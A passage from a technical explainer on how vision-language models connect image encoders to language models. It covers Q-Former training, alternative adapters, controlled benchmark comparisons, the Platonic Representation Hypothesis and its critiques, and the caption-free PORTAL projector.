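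The matching objective, like SigLIP's loss, trains the model to predict whether an image and a caption belong together. The mask lets the queries and caption tokens all attend to one another. Copying from the caption does not help, because the caption alone does not show whether it matches the image. A small classifier scores each of the 32 outputs, and the scores are averaged. Li and colleagues chose wrong captions that resembled the right ones. For a photograph of a dog on a beach, a caption about a dog on a lawn is a harder test than one about a train.

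For caption generation, the Q-Former predicts each word from the queries and the words before it. The self-attention mask lets text tokens attend to all the queries and to earlier text, but lets the queries attend only to each other. If the queries could attend to the text, they would leak information about later words to earlier positions, and the prediction would become trivial. Because the text tokens have no cross-attention to the image, everything the caption needs from the image must pass through the 32 queries. Of the training objectives, this one most directly trains the queries to collect everything the caption mentions.

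Training the Q-Former to generate captions also made it slightly better at finding the right caption for an image, a task that involves no generation. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the Q-Former and encoder for this task on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The right caption came first 85.4% of the time with the generation objective and 84.5% without it.

### The second stage, with a frozen language model

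In the second stage, Li and colleagues add the linear layer, place the 32 image tokens before the text embeddings and train the Q-Former on the language model's own loss. OPT, which simply continues text, has to produce the whole caption. FlanT5 has an encoder for its input and a decoder for its output, so the caption is split in two. The encoder receives the first part with the image tokens, and the decoder has to produce the rest. Gradients pass back through the frozen language model, as in the first stage of LLaVA's training.

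Skipping the first stage substantially lowered accuracy on visual questions with both language models. With OPT, accuracy also fell sharply as training continued. Li and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, but OPT's weights were frozen, so the adapter's output must have gotten worse. A plausible explanation is that the caption loss alone doesn't train a large adapter well if the adapter hasn't already learned how images relate to text.

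This preparation takes far more training than LLaVA's. With the largest encoder, 250,000 steps of 1,680 images add up to 420 million image presentations, while LLaVA-1.5 trained its adapter on 558,000 captions. For the largest model, the first stage took almost six days and the second almost three on 16 A100 graphics processors. Choraria, Basu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Semantically Grounded QFormer for Efficient Vision Language Understanding* that developers can reuse the result of the first stage with any language model but must repeat the second stage for each new one.

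Choraria and colleagues also argue that the Q-Former's output enters the language model at the wrong place. They passed the same Wikipedia text through FlanT5 and through a Q-Former with BERT's original weights, then fitted a linear layer to map the Q-Former's outputs to FlanT5's vectors. The mapping fit FlanT5's encoder outputs better than its text embeddings. They attribute this to the Q-Former's outputs representing the meaning of a passage, whereas text embeddings represent separate words. The test used no images and no trained Q-Former, so it is mainly evidence about BERT.

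One redesign sends the Q-Former's output straight to FlanT5's decoder and also gives the Q-Former the encoded prompt. In a small model trained only on visual questions, this raised accuracy from 57.7% to 63.3%. Neither version went through the first training stage, so the comparison does not show whether a fully trained Q-Former has the same problem.

### How InstructBLIP uses the question

In BLIP-2's second stage, an image produces the same 32 tokens whatever the user asks, so the language model must answer a question about a car's colour and one about the weather from the same summary. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) feeds the question to the Q-Former as well as to the language model. The question enters through the text route, and self-attention mixes it with the queries before they reach the image features. This changes the cross-attention weights, and therefore what information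 the queries collect, but not the encoder's features. Li and colleagues had already used this arrangement when they fine-tuned BLIP-2 for question answering, and InstructBLIP extended it to many kinds of instructions.

Dai and colleagues started from BLIP-2 and trained only the Q-Former, on 13 datasets rewritten as instructions. They then repeated the training without giving the Q-Former the instruction. With FlanT5-XL as the language model, accuracy on science questions with images fell from 70.4 to 63.4%. With Vicuna-7B, it fell from 52.2 to 36.8% on iVQA, a set of questions about videos, but only from 49.2 to 48.2% on GQA, which asks about objects and their relations in photographs. The benefit of giving the Q-Former the instruction varies a lot by task. Because the Q-Former's output then depends on the instruction, it must run again for each new question about the same image, which adds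 computation.

Keeping the language model frozen also made it harder for InstructBLIP to give answers of the right length. Many of its training questions have one-word answers. Liu and colleagues explain that only the Q-Former could learn when to answer briefly, so its few output vectors had to control the length of the reply as well as describe the image. In their example, a user asks whether a picture is unusual and requests a detailed explanation, and InstructBLIP answers "yes". LLaVA-1.5 avoids this by training the language model and stating the desired format in the prompt.

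### What a fixed number of outputs can lose

The encoder outputs 257 × 1,024 = 263,168 numbers, about 10.7 times as many as the Q-Former's 32 × 768 = 24,576. The final linear layer expands the Q-Former's output to 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers for Vicuna-7B, but it cannot restore information missing from that output. LLaVA-1.5 starts from 589,824 numbers, 24 times as many as the Q-Former passes on, partly because its input image is larger.

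These ratios overstate the loss of information. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has only 150,528 values, so the encoder's output is larger than its input and must contain some redundancy. Neighbouring patches of blue sky are also largely redundant. How much an adapter can safely discard depends on the image and the question.

A Q-Former produces a fixed number of outputs, regardless of the image's resolution or content. With 32 queries, a page of small print gets 32 vectors, the same number as a photograph of a single apple. For question answering, Li and colleagues raised the image size to 490 pixels, which gives 1,225 patches, but kept 32 queries, so each output had to cover 38 patches on average, compared with eight at the original size.

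Averaging can also remove specific kinds of information, such as counts. If a query puts all its weight on the apples in an image, and the apples have identical features, the average is the same for two apples as for five. This loss is not inevitable, because real features differ with position and surroundings, and the Q-Former collects information in six rounds with several attention heads. But nothing in the structure prevents it, and training on captions that rarely mention exact numbers does little to discourage it.

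*Honeybee* (Cha, Kang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem using a resampler, a simpler adapter that also uses learned queries. In the paper's example, the resampler's attention falls mostly on a man in the foreground, with little on the meals, cups and people around him. This is a single picture, but it fits the weak spatial scores the paper reports.

### Simpler ways to connect the two models

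A linear layer or a small perceptron avoids this kind of bottleneck. A matrix that turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096 can preserve all the information in them, and each patch keeps its own token in the original order. The language model then has to process every token.

The Perceiver Resampler, introduced in *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), predates the Q-Former. It uses 64 learned queries to collect information from images or video frames. Unlike the Q-Former, it has no text route and no separate stage of contrastive and matching training. Its 64 output vectors also reach the language model differently. Text positions attend to them directly through new cross-attention layers placed between the frozen layers, and the vectors never enter the model's input sequence. A gate multiplies each new layer's output by tanh(α), where α starts at zero, so at the start of training the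 model behaves exactly like the original language model.

Flamingo avoids the representation gap in its usual form because the frozen layers never process image vectors as if they were text. They receive only text vectors to which the new layers have added visual information. However, the largest Flamingo has 10.2 billion trained parameters, too many for a lightweight adapter.

Cha and colleagues designed the C-Abstractor to reduce the number of tokens without losing the layout of the image. It puts the patch features back into their grid and applies three convolutional blocks, which combine each position with its neighbours. It then averages the grid down to a smaller one, such as 12 by 12, and applies three more convolutional blocks. The output can have any square number of tokens, and each still corresponds to a region of the image.

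A patch merger also produces a coarser grid but needs no convolutions. The version in Qwen2.5-VL takes each square of four neighbouring patches, joins their features end to end and passes the longer vector through a two-layer perceptron. With features like LLaVA's, four vectors of 1,024 numbers would become one of 4,096, the length of Vicuna's embeddings. The merger can therefore cut the number of tokens by three-quarters without having to discard anything, but the language model can no longer attend to the four patches separately.

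The parameter counts for the linear layer, perceptron and patch merger below assume encoder features of 1,024 numbers and text embeddings of 4,096.

| Adapter | Operation | Output vectors | Parameters | Spatial position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer (LLaVA) | One matrix, applied to each patch | One per patch, 256 at 224 pixels | 4 million | Original grid order |
| Two-layer perceptron (LLaVA-1.5) | Two matrices with a nonlinear function between, applied to each patch | One per patch, 576 at 336 pixels | 21 million | Original grid order |
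| Q-Former (BLIP-2) | Learned queries with self-attention and cross-attention | 32 | 188 million, including the text route | Only what the features contain |
| Perceiver Resampler (Flamingo) | Learned queries with cross-attention | 64 | 105 million in Cha and colleagues' resampler | Only what the features contain |
| C-Abstractor (Honeybee) | Convolutions, averaging, more convolutions | Any square number, often 144 | About 19 times a two-layer perceptron | Coarser grid |
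| Patch merger (Qwen2.5-VL) | Joins four neighbouring patches, then a perceptron | One per four patches, 144 from 576 | 34 million | Coarser grid |

### Comparing adapters under the same conditions

Published models differ in data, image size and language model as well as in their adapters, so ranking the models is a poor way to compare their adapters. Cha and colleagues held the other parts fixed, using the same CLIP encoder and Vicuna-7B throughout and training every model in the usual two stages. They tested the models on six tasks that require spatial understanding, such as locating an object, and on three general benchmarks. Both scores in the table are averages on a scale of 0 to 100.

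| Adapter | Image tokens | Spatial tasks | General benchmarks | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 256 | 52.6 | 70.0 | 3.04 |
| Resampler | 144 | 43.9 | 64.2 | 2.28 |
| Resampler | 256 | 45.6 | 67.2 | 3.12 |
| C-Abstractor | 144 | 53.5 | 70.6 | 2.23 |
| C-Abstractor | 256 | 56.3 | 71.6 | 3.07 |

The resampler did worse than the linear layer even with the same number of tokens, so token count alone cannot explain its weakness. With 400 tokens, its general score rose only to 68.1. The gap was widest on the position questions in the MME benchmark, where the linear layer scored 140.0 and the resampler 73.3. MME adds accuracy on single yes-or-no questions to accuracy on pairs of them, so random guessing scores about 75, which means the resampler had learned nothing measurable about position in this setting.

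Developers care about the number of tokens because it affects training time. Most of the computation happens in the language model and grows with the number of tokens. With 256 tokens each, the resampler and the linear layer took almost the same time per training step, although the resampler has 105 million parameters and the linear layer 4 million. Reducing the number of tokens to 144 shortened the step by about a quarter.

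The C-Abstractor preserves local context, which Cha and colleagues credit for its success, but their own tests suggest that this is only part of the reason. Adding position information to the resampler's input raised its score on the general benchmarks only from 64.2 to 64.4. When they built the C-Abstractor from plain convolutions, which are just as local, its score fell from 70.6 to 65.0, barely above the resampler's. How easily an adapter trains may matter as much as whether it preserves the image's layout.

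Flamingo's comparison had the opposite result. When Alayrac and colleagues replaced the resampler in their 3-billion-parameter model with a perceptron, the overall score fell from 70.7 to 66.6. Most of the drop came from describing images and videos. On the two sets of questions about still images, the two adapters scored about the same (42.2 and 54.7 for the perceptron, 42.1 and 55.8 for the resampler).

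The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Flamingo kept its language model frozen, fed in image vectors through special cross-attention layers, and used training data that included over two billion images and videos with text. Cha and colleagues trained the language model and used far less data. They also did not give their resampler the contrastive, matching and captioning stage that Li and colleagues found essential for the Q-Former. Their result is good evidence against using learned queries in a LLaVA-style recipe, but weaker evidence against using a fully trained Q-Former with a frozen language model, as Li and colleagues intended.

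The choice among the simplest adapters makes little difference to benchmark scores. When Liu and colleagues replaced LLaVA's linear layer with a two-layer perceptron, the GQA score rose from 46.8 to 47.3 and the MME score from 1,324 to 1,355. Adding a single question-answering dataset had earlier raised the MME score much more, from 810 to 1,197. Cha and colleagues found that a linear layer and a two-layer perceptron differed by only 0.2 points, and that a six-layer perceptron did worse than either.

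Even the perceptron's small advantage may come from how it trains. In Gröger and colleagues' tests with a language model of 1 billion parameters, a perceptron trained in the usual two stages averaged 41.6 and a linear layer averaged 39.9. When they skipped the first stage and set the starting weights from summary statistics of the image features and text embeddings, the linear layer scored 44.7 and the perceptron 44.2. This suggests that the nonlinear function isn't necessary to connect the two models, since a better starting point removed its advantage. They also cite Apple's MM1 study, which found that image resolution and the mix of training data matter more than the design of the adapter.

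### Which adapters do current models use?

Developers have largely moved from learned queries to perceptrons and patch mergers. In late 2023, Cha and colleagues wrote that developers of recent models preferred resamplers and Q-Formers to linear layers, mostly because they could then choose the number of tokens freely. Alibaba's first Qwen-VL, from 2023, used a resampler with 256 outputs. Qwen2-VL replaced it with a patch merger in 2024, and Qwen2.5-VL kept that design. Moonshot's KimiVL and Zhipu's GLM-4.1V, both from 2025, also halve the grid in each direction and then apply a perceptron. In October 2026, Gröger and colleagues used LLaVA's two-layer perceptron as the default adapter in their experiments.

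Support for images of different sizes is one likely reason for the change. *Visual Funnel* (2025) notes that Qwen2-VL processes images at their own aspect ratios instead of resizing them to a fixed square. A patch merger suits this because its output grows with the image, whereas a standard Q-Former produces 32 tokens whatever the image's size. With patches of 14 pixels, the merger produces 256 tokens for an image of 448 by 448 pixels and 1,600 for a scanned page of 1,120 by 1,120.

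The other reason is probably the move to joint training. A frozen language model cannot adapt to its new input, which makes a large, carefully prepared adapter worthwhile. When developers train the language model too, it can learn to use its own attention to select the patches relevant to the user's question, which it already has. The Q-Former then duplicates selection that a much larger network can do.

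Researchers now use the Q-Former mainly as a point of comparison. *Visual Funnel* tested its method on InstructBLIP in December 2025, alongside LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, to cover different designs. Vo includes BLIP-2 among the representative architectures in a 2026 textbook. Researchers therefore still publish results on Q-Former models, including results on adversarial images, and these may not carry over to the perceptrons and patch mergers in newer systems.

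## Why can a small adapter join two models that were trained apart?

LLaVA-1.5's adapter needs only a few hours of training to connect a vision encoder to a language model over 300 times the adapter's size. One explanation is that the encoder and the language model have already learned similar things about the world, so the adapter only has to map one model's representations onto the other's. Another is that a rough match is enough, because once the adapter puts image features into a form the language model can process, the language model learns to use them during joint training. Both could be partly true. If the first is right, an adapter should still work well when the language model is frozen. If the second is right, it should work less well, because a frozen model can't learn to use the new features.

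### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared model of reality. A photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence describing it come from the same scene. If one network learns enough about photographs and another learns enough about sentences, both should represent such scenes, and the relations between them, in much the same way.

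Separately trained networks have no common coordinates, so Huh and colleagues compared how each network arranges the same items. They took 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia, gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and found the k nearest neighbours of every item within each model. If Aᵢ is the list of neighbours for image i and Bᵢ is the list for its caption, the score is

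(1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k.

With k = 10, a photograph of a lighthouse scores 0.2 if two of its ten nearest photographs have captions that are also among the ten nearest to the lighthouse's caption. Random lists would score 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbour lists overlapped with those of vision models such as DINOv2. CLIP's overlap was higher still, as expected for a model trained on captions. But the scores reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

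"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why networks might converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves less room for variation. Larger networks can come closer to the best representation, if there is one, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealised case. Certain contrastive models learn vectors f(a) and f(b) for which

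f(a)·f(b) ≈ log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. The logarithm measures how much more often they do so than chance would predict. If every image corresponds to exactly one text and vice versa, these probabilities are the same for images and texts, so the dot products match too, apart from the constant. Two sets of vectors with identical dot products can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which a single matrix can undo. In that ideal world, a linear adapter would be all that anyone needed.

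Real captions violate the assumption because many pictures fit the same caption. Some ideas, such as a belief in free speech, are easy to express in writing but hard to show in a photograph. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions gave higher scores, which suggests that missing information accounts for part of the difference.

### Does the agreement survive closer testing?

Size alone can make networks look more alike, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two sets of n centred vectors, stored as the rows of X and Y:

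CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries in a matrix. The result is 1 if one set is a rotated copy of the other, and ideally it would be 0 for unrelated sets. In a limited sample, however, unrelated vectors always show some accidental correlation, and wider networks offer more dimensions in which to find it. For random vectors with d entries, the score is roughly d/(n + d), so 1,024 pairs of unrelated vectors with 1,024 entries each would score about 0.5.

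Depth causes a similar problem. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest similarity score, which tends to rise with the number of layers even when the models have nothing in common.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched their images, repeated the comparison many times, and found the threshold τ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. A raw score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below the threshold. For example, a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

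Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for overlap between neighbour lists stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close together but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

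*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agreement on neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection, and two models may list the same ones because nothing closer is available. When the collection was enlarged to 15 million items, the overlap between the models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, a vision model can match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same model of car. The remaining overlap is very small, though still thousands of times higher than chance.

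A harder test lowers any score, so the overlap between vision and language models should be compared with the overlap between models trained on the same kind of data. Those same-data pairs kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues set the neighbourhood to always be 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language models also stayed stable. The two kinds of model thus seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

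Better captions close only part of this difference. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs, but agreement stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. They also compared how vision and language models rank all the distances between items. Agreement was highest, at 0.75, when they used only the three strongest directions of variation, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Newer language models also do not continue the original trend. When Koepke and colleagues measured ability with reasoning tests, the line fitted to older models predicted the newer models' scores less well than a simple average did.

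Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* that other representations are converging towards that of language. They searched from an item to its neighbours in one model, then to those items' neighbours in the other, and checked whether this led back to the original item. It did 57.7% of the time in one direction and 56.6% in the other. They treat this asymmetry as evidence for their hypothesis, but their own simulations show that tighter clustering in one model is enough to produce such an asymmetry, so it is weak evidence about what representations are converging towards.

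An adapter can learn finer distinctions than the coarse categories on which the two models agree. Nearest neighbours depend mainly on the properties that change a model's vectors most. If a car's pose changes the encoder's features a lot and its make changes them only a little, a matrix can shrink the first effect and stretch the second, which changes the neighbours. Training on captions teaches an adapter which differences to stretch. These studies also compare one vector per image with one per caption, at whichever layers match best, whereas an adapter has to turn individual patches into inputs for the language model's first layer. Shared structure may make the adapter's task easier, but neighbour scores do not measure by how much.

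### Word directions and rotations

In November 2026, Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, looked at what internal vectors do to a model's output. For each word t, they computed the direction in a layer's hidden vectors that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word:

vₜ = Jᵀuₜ.

Here uₜ is the word's row in the output matrix, and J is an average Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change at this layer affects the final layer.

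They then looked for a rotation that turns one model's word directions into another's. With the centred directions for a set of shared words as the rows of X and Y, they factorised YᵀX into UΣVᵀ, the singular value decomposition, and used R = UVᵀ. This gives the best match possible without stretching any direction. The important test uses words left out of the fit. If a rotation fitted without "elephant" also works for that word, the two models must arrange their words in a similar way.

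Murphy and Brostow fitted the rotation between language models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. They added a rotated word direction to the receiving model's hidden vectors and recorded how the probabilities of thousands of other words changed. In late layers, these changes correlated at 0.72 with those caused by the model's own direction for the word. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.78, so the rotation achieved 92% of that correlation.

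This can be consistent with the poor fit that Lee and colleagues found between two language models' text embeddings. A linear map that removes only 20% of the squared error still produces vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.45 to their targets, far above chance in thousands of dimensions. Murphy and Brostow also used directions from deeper layers, where models matched more closely than in their output matrices.

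The rotation also works from text to images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions in Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL. They added it to the patches in one half of a picture of two dogs, and Qwen3-VL reported an elephant in that half only. This worked in 92% of tests across all the animals and objects they tried. But Qwen3-VL learned from images and text together, so its training may have created the agreement between the two models.

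Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. A rotated word direction from a language model raised the matching class's score only 23% as much as the classifier's own direction did. From classifier to language model, the figure was 20%. The best linear map did only slightly better, at 27% and 23%. About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes. Murphy and Brostow describe the models as agreeing "approximately up to a rotation", meaning that a rotation captures most of what any linear map can transfer. Between these models, the best linear map transfers about a quarter of the full effect.

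The result does not carry over directly to the encoders in most vision-language models. DINOv2 and DINOv3 showed no such alignment. CLIP and SigLIP 2 showed it, but it disappeared after Murphy and Brostow removed what the text encoder could account for. The classifiers also had some indirect help from language, since they learned to separate 1,000 categories that people have words for.

### Linear maps between frozen models

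A more direct test of shared structure is to freeze both models and train only a linear layer between them. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) did this in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* with GPT-J, a text-only language model with 6 billion parameters. Their method, LiMBeR, trains a layer for each encoder on 3 million captioned web images. They then asked GPT-J to describe new images and answer questions about them. The encoders had learned from captions (CLIP), from labelled photographs (NF-ResNet50) or from images alone (BEIT). An encoder with random weights and a blind control show how well GPT-J could do by guessing.

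| Encoder | Trained on | Caption score (CIDEr) | Named the right animal | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Images with captions | 54.9 | 59% | 40.3 |
| NF-ResNet50 | Labelled images | 36.2 | 43% | 39.2 |
| BEIT | Images only | 22.3 | 13% | 31.7 |
| NF-ResNet50, random weights | Nothing | 4.8 | 0.4% | 37.4 |
| None (blind control) | – | – | – | 37.0 |

CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches human-written captions. The questions are about photographs and come from the VQA2 dataset. Each prompt included four worked examples.

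A linear layer was enough for GPT-J to describe pictures. With CLIP as the encoder, it wrote better captions (54.9 against 47.5) than Merullo and colleagues' own version of MAGMA, a similar system that also trains the encoder and small modules inside the language model. But caption scores can overstate how much visual information reaches the model. If GPT-J recognises a beach, it may add a sandcastle because the two often appear together in text. Answering questions about pictures is a stricter test, and on it GPT-J with CLIP beat the blind control by only 3.3 points.

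The encoder's training made a large difference. With BEIT, GPT-J rarely named the right animal, but its wrong answers tended to be similar animals, such as a rabbit instead of a squirrel, and were about as close to the right answer as its wrong answers with CLIP. When Merullo and colleagues used a version of BEIT further trained on image classification, the caption score rose from 22.3 to 51.0. Classification teaches an encoder to separate the categories that people name, even if they look alike, and a linear layer can then pass those distinctions to the language model. The encoders also supplied different numbers of vectors per image, from 2 for NF-ResNet50 to 196 for BEIT, so the comparison is not exact.

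*Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) connects a frozen vision model and a frozen language model with linear layers. One layer converts image features into inputs for the language model, and another converts text into the vision model's space.

Merullo and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that vision and language models learn similar concepts, but a linear layer could succeed without this similarity. If 1,000 concepts have linearly independent feature vectors, then for any 1,000 targets, even random ones, some matrix maps each concept to its target. A matrix trained on captions could therefore learn the connection for each common concept separately. Shared structure is needed for the map to also work on concepts that were not in its training data. Murphy and Brostow tested this with held-out words and found a real but partial effect between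 text-free classifiers and language models.

### How much does an adapter learn from captions?

Adapters seem to gain little from extra captions, which suggests that they don't learn detailed links between images and words. In *Rethinking Projector Training*, from October 2026, Gröger and colleagues trained projectors on different fractions of LLaVA's 558,000 captions, then ran the same joint training each time. With MobileLLaMA, a language model of 1.4 billion parameters, the average score on 16 benchmarks was 30.9 without any captions, 37.1 with 10% of them, 37.7 with 20% and 38.2 with all of them. The first tenth of the data thus provided about 85% of the benefit. A separate set of 1.2 million captions did no better, with a highest average of 38.1.

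Gröger and colleagues conclude that this stage aligns the two models only coarsely. But the early plateau could also mean that a projector learns a precise map quickly. A tenth of the data is still 55,800 images, which contain 32 million patches, while the projector for this language model has about 6 million parameters. Scores for reading text levelled off somewhat later. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, the score was 17.0 without captions, 32.1 with a tenth of them and 35.7 with all of them.

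They also trained two projectors from the same random starting weights, each on a different set of captions, and mixed their weights in various proportions. Every mixture they tried had a higher average score than either original, and an equal mixture did best. This suggests that many different projectors work about equally well, at least near a shared starting point.

Projectors trained on the same captions from different starting weights could not be mixed. Each had a CIDEr score of about 80, but their average scored 0.7. This does not mean that the two projectors did different things to an image. The order of the units inside a two-layer perceptron is arbitrary, and averaging can cancel out two networks that compute the same function. Suppose φ is GELU, the nonlinear function in LLaVA-1.5's projector. A small network with two inner units can compute

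φ(x) − φ(−x) = x.

A second network with its units in the opposite order gives the same output for every x. But averaging the two networks' weights sets each inner weight to (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and the output weights also average to zero, so the averaged network always returns zero. This failure is therefore little evidence of how precise an adapter has to be.

### PORTAL: an adapter built without captions

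If coarse alignment is enough, overall statistics should be sufficient to build a working adapter, without any data on which images match which words. Gröger and colleagues did this with a method called PORTAL. It uses the average of the image features, the directions in which they vary most, and the spread along each direction, together with the same statistics for text embeddings. They used 1,024 unlabelled photographs and the language model's embedding table, and the calculation took less than 30 seconds on one graphics card.

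Let μₛ be the mean of the image features (the source) and μₜ the mean of the text embeddings (the target). The columns of Vₛ and Vₜ are the 512 directions with the most variation on each side, in order, and σₛ and σₜ are the spreads (standard deviations) along them. To convert an image feature x, PORTAL subtracts the image mean and measures how far the result extends along each image direction, Vₛᵀ(x − μₛ). It divides each value by the image spread and multiplies it by the text spread. Finally, it uses the new values as distances along the text directions and adds the text mean. Written as one linear layer, Wx + b, this is

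W = Vₜ diag(σₜ/σₛ) Vₛᵀ and b = μₜ − Wμₛ,

where diag(·) is a matrix with the given numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The average image feature becomes Wμₛ + b = μₜ, the average text embedding. The covariance of the output also matches that of the text embeddings along the chosen directions, since

WΣₛWᵀ = Vₜ diag(σₜ/σₛ) diag(σₛ²) diag(σₜ/σₛ) Vₜᵀ = Vₜ diag(σₜ²) Vₜᵀ.

When both distributions are Gaussian and the directions are paired in this order, the formula gives the optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into the other while moving the points as little as possible.

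A case with two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose the directions of variation are simply the two axes. The image features have mean (3, −1) and spreads (10, 2), and the text embeddings have mean (0.1, 0) and spreads (0.05, 0.02). W then multiplies the first value by 0.05/10 = 0.005 and the second by 0.02/2 = 0.01, and

b = (0.1 − 0.005 × 3, 0 − 0.01 × (−1)) = (0.085, 0.01).

An image feature of (13, 1) becomes

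(0.005 × 13 + 0.085, 0.01 × 1 + 0.01) = (0.15, 0.02).

The feature started one standard deviation above the image mean on both axes and ended one standard deviation above the text mean on both.

To fit this into LLaVA-1.5's projector, Gröger and colleagues used W and b as the first layer and set the second layer to pass its input through unchanged. There is a GELU between the two layers, so the match is exact only before the GELU. GELU roughly halves small values, whether positive or negative, and most entries in a text embedding are small enough for this to apply, so it mainly shortens the image token vectors.

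### Results on seven pairs of models

Gröger and colleagues compared PORTAL with a projector trained on all 558,000 captions and with one with random weights. They then gave each version the same joint training on 665,000 instructions. The first three columns of numbers are averages over 16 benchmarks. The last column shows PORTAL's score on text and charts as a percentage of the trained projector's.

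| Encoder and language model | Trained on captions | Random | PORTAL | PORTAL on text and charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Vicuna 1.5 7B | 48.0 | 44.9 | 47.4 | 96.6% |
| SigLIP, Vicuna 1.5 7B | 49.0 | 40.5 | 48.7 | 97.6% |
| CLIP, LLaMA 3.1 8B | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.2 | 103.9% |
| CLIP, LLaMA 3.2 1B | 41.6 | 41.5 | 44.2 | 112.1% |
| CLIP, Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.6 | 48.6 | 51.7 | 92.6% |
| CLIP, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 37.6 | 37.7 | 39.9 | 121.1% |
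| CLIP, OLMo 2 1B | 43.8 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 92.9% |

PORTAL's overall score ranged from 96.3% to 106.2% of the trained projector's. The improvement over random weights was largest with SigLIP and Vicuna, where the random projector did worst. Small differences in the table may be noise, because nearly all the runs used a single random seed. For instance, in another experiment with CLIP and LLaMA 3.1 8B, the random projector averaged 51.4 instead of 50.4.

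PORTAL's main weakness was reading text in images, though not with every language model. With Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy on questions about scanned documents fell from 23.0 with the trained projector to 18.9 with PORTAL. Gröger and colleagues suggest that means and spreads cannot capture the layout of individual characters. That cannot fully explain the weakness, because PORTAL beat the trained projector on these tasks with all the LLaMA models and with the smallest Qwen. Some of those gains look large because the trained baseline was poor. With Qwen 2.5 0.5B, for example, document accuracy rose from 9.4 to 14.6.

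The exact formula for matching distributions does not seem to matter much. With CLIP and Vicuna, two older methods that also match distributions without captions reached 96.5% and 98.0% of the trained projector's score, against 98.8% for PORTAL. Adding a few captions helped more than changing the formula. A projector that started from PORTAL needed only about 4,000 captions to equal one trained on all 558,000.

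### What joint training can hide

PORTAL doesn't use paired images and text, so it has no information about which image features should correspond to which text embeddings. It matches the direction in which the image features vary most with the direction in which the text embeddings vary most, whatever the two represent. Even the sign is arbitrary, because a direction and its opposite describe the same spread. Reversing the first text direction in the example would send (13, 1) to (0.05, 0.02) instead of (0.15, 0.02), but the output would have the same mean and covariance. With 512 directions there are 2⁵¹² possible combinations of signs, and the mean and covariance give no reason to prefer one that maps a dog's image features to the position of the word "dog".

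The language model can make up for this during joint training. PORTAL sends similar patches to similar vectors and keeps most different patches apart, so the language model receives a consistent code, and training on 665,000 instructions can then teach it what the code means. The clearest evidence comes from the random projectors, which also start with no link between images and words. After joint training, three of the seven did about as well as the projectors trained on captions. In those pairs, the benchmark scores are a poor measure of how well the adapter matched the two models before joint training.

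This may also help explain some conflicting advice about the caption stage. Gröger and colleagues note that one earlier study, Prismatic, found that developers could skip it, while another, Cambrian-1, found that increasing it to 2.5 million captions helped. In their own results, skipping it barely reduced performance for some pairs of models but reduced it by 8.5 points for one.

Gröger and colleagues point to the spread of token directions to explain why PORTAL should be a better starting point than random weights, since the language model normalises away length before attention. The standard deviation of the cosine similarity between image tokens from different pictures was 0.23 for CLIP's features and for random projectors, about 0.10 for PORTAL, and 0.05 to 0.06 for text embeddings. But attention compares tokens within a single picture, where the figure was between 0.23 and 0.25 for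 both PORTAL and random projectors. Matching the length of text embeddings might matter just as much, because long vectors change direction slowly inside a language model.

Separating the adapter's contribution from this kind of learning requires a frozen language model. LiMBeR met this condition, and researchers have recently repeated the test with a much larger model, GLM-5.2. In LiMBeR, GPT-J's weights stayed fixed, so its ability to name 59% of the animals must have come from the features and the linear layer. Unlike PORTAL's, though, that layer was trained on captions. PORTAL's success after joint training therefore gives no reason to expect that a frozen language model could use its output.

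## Where inside the language model do image tokens come to resemble text?

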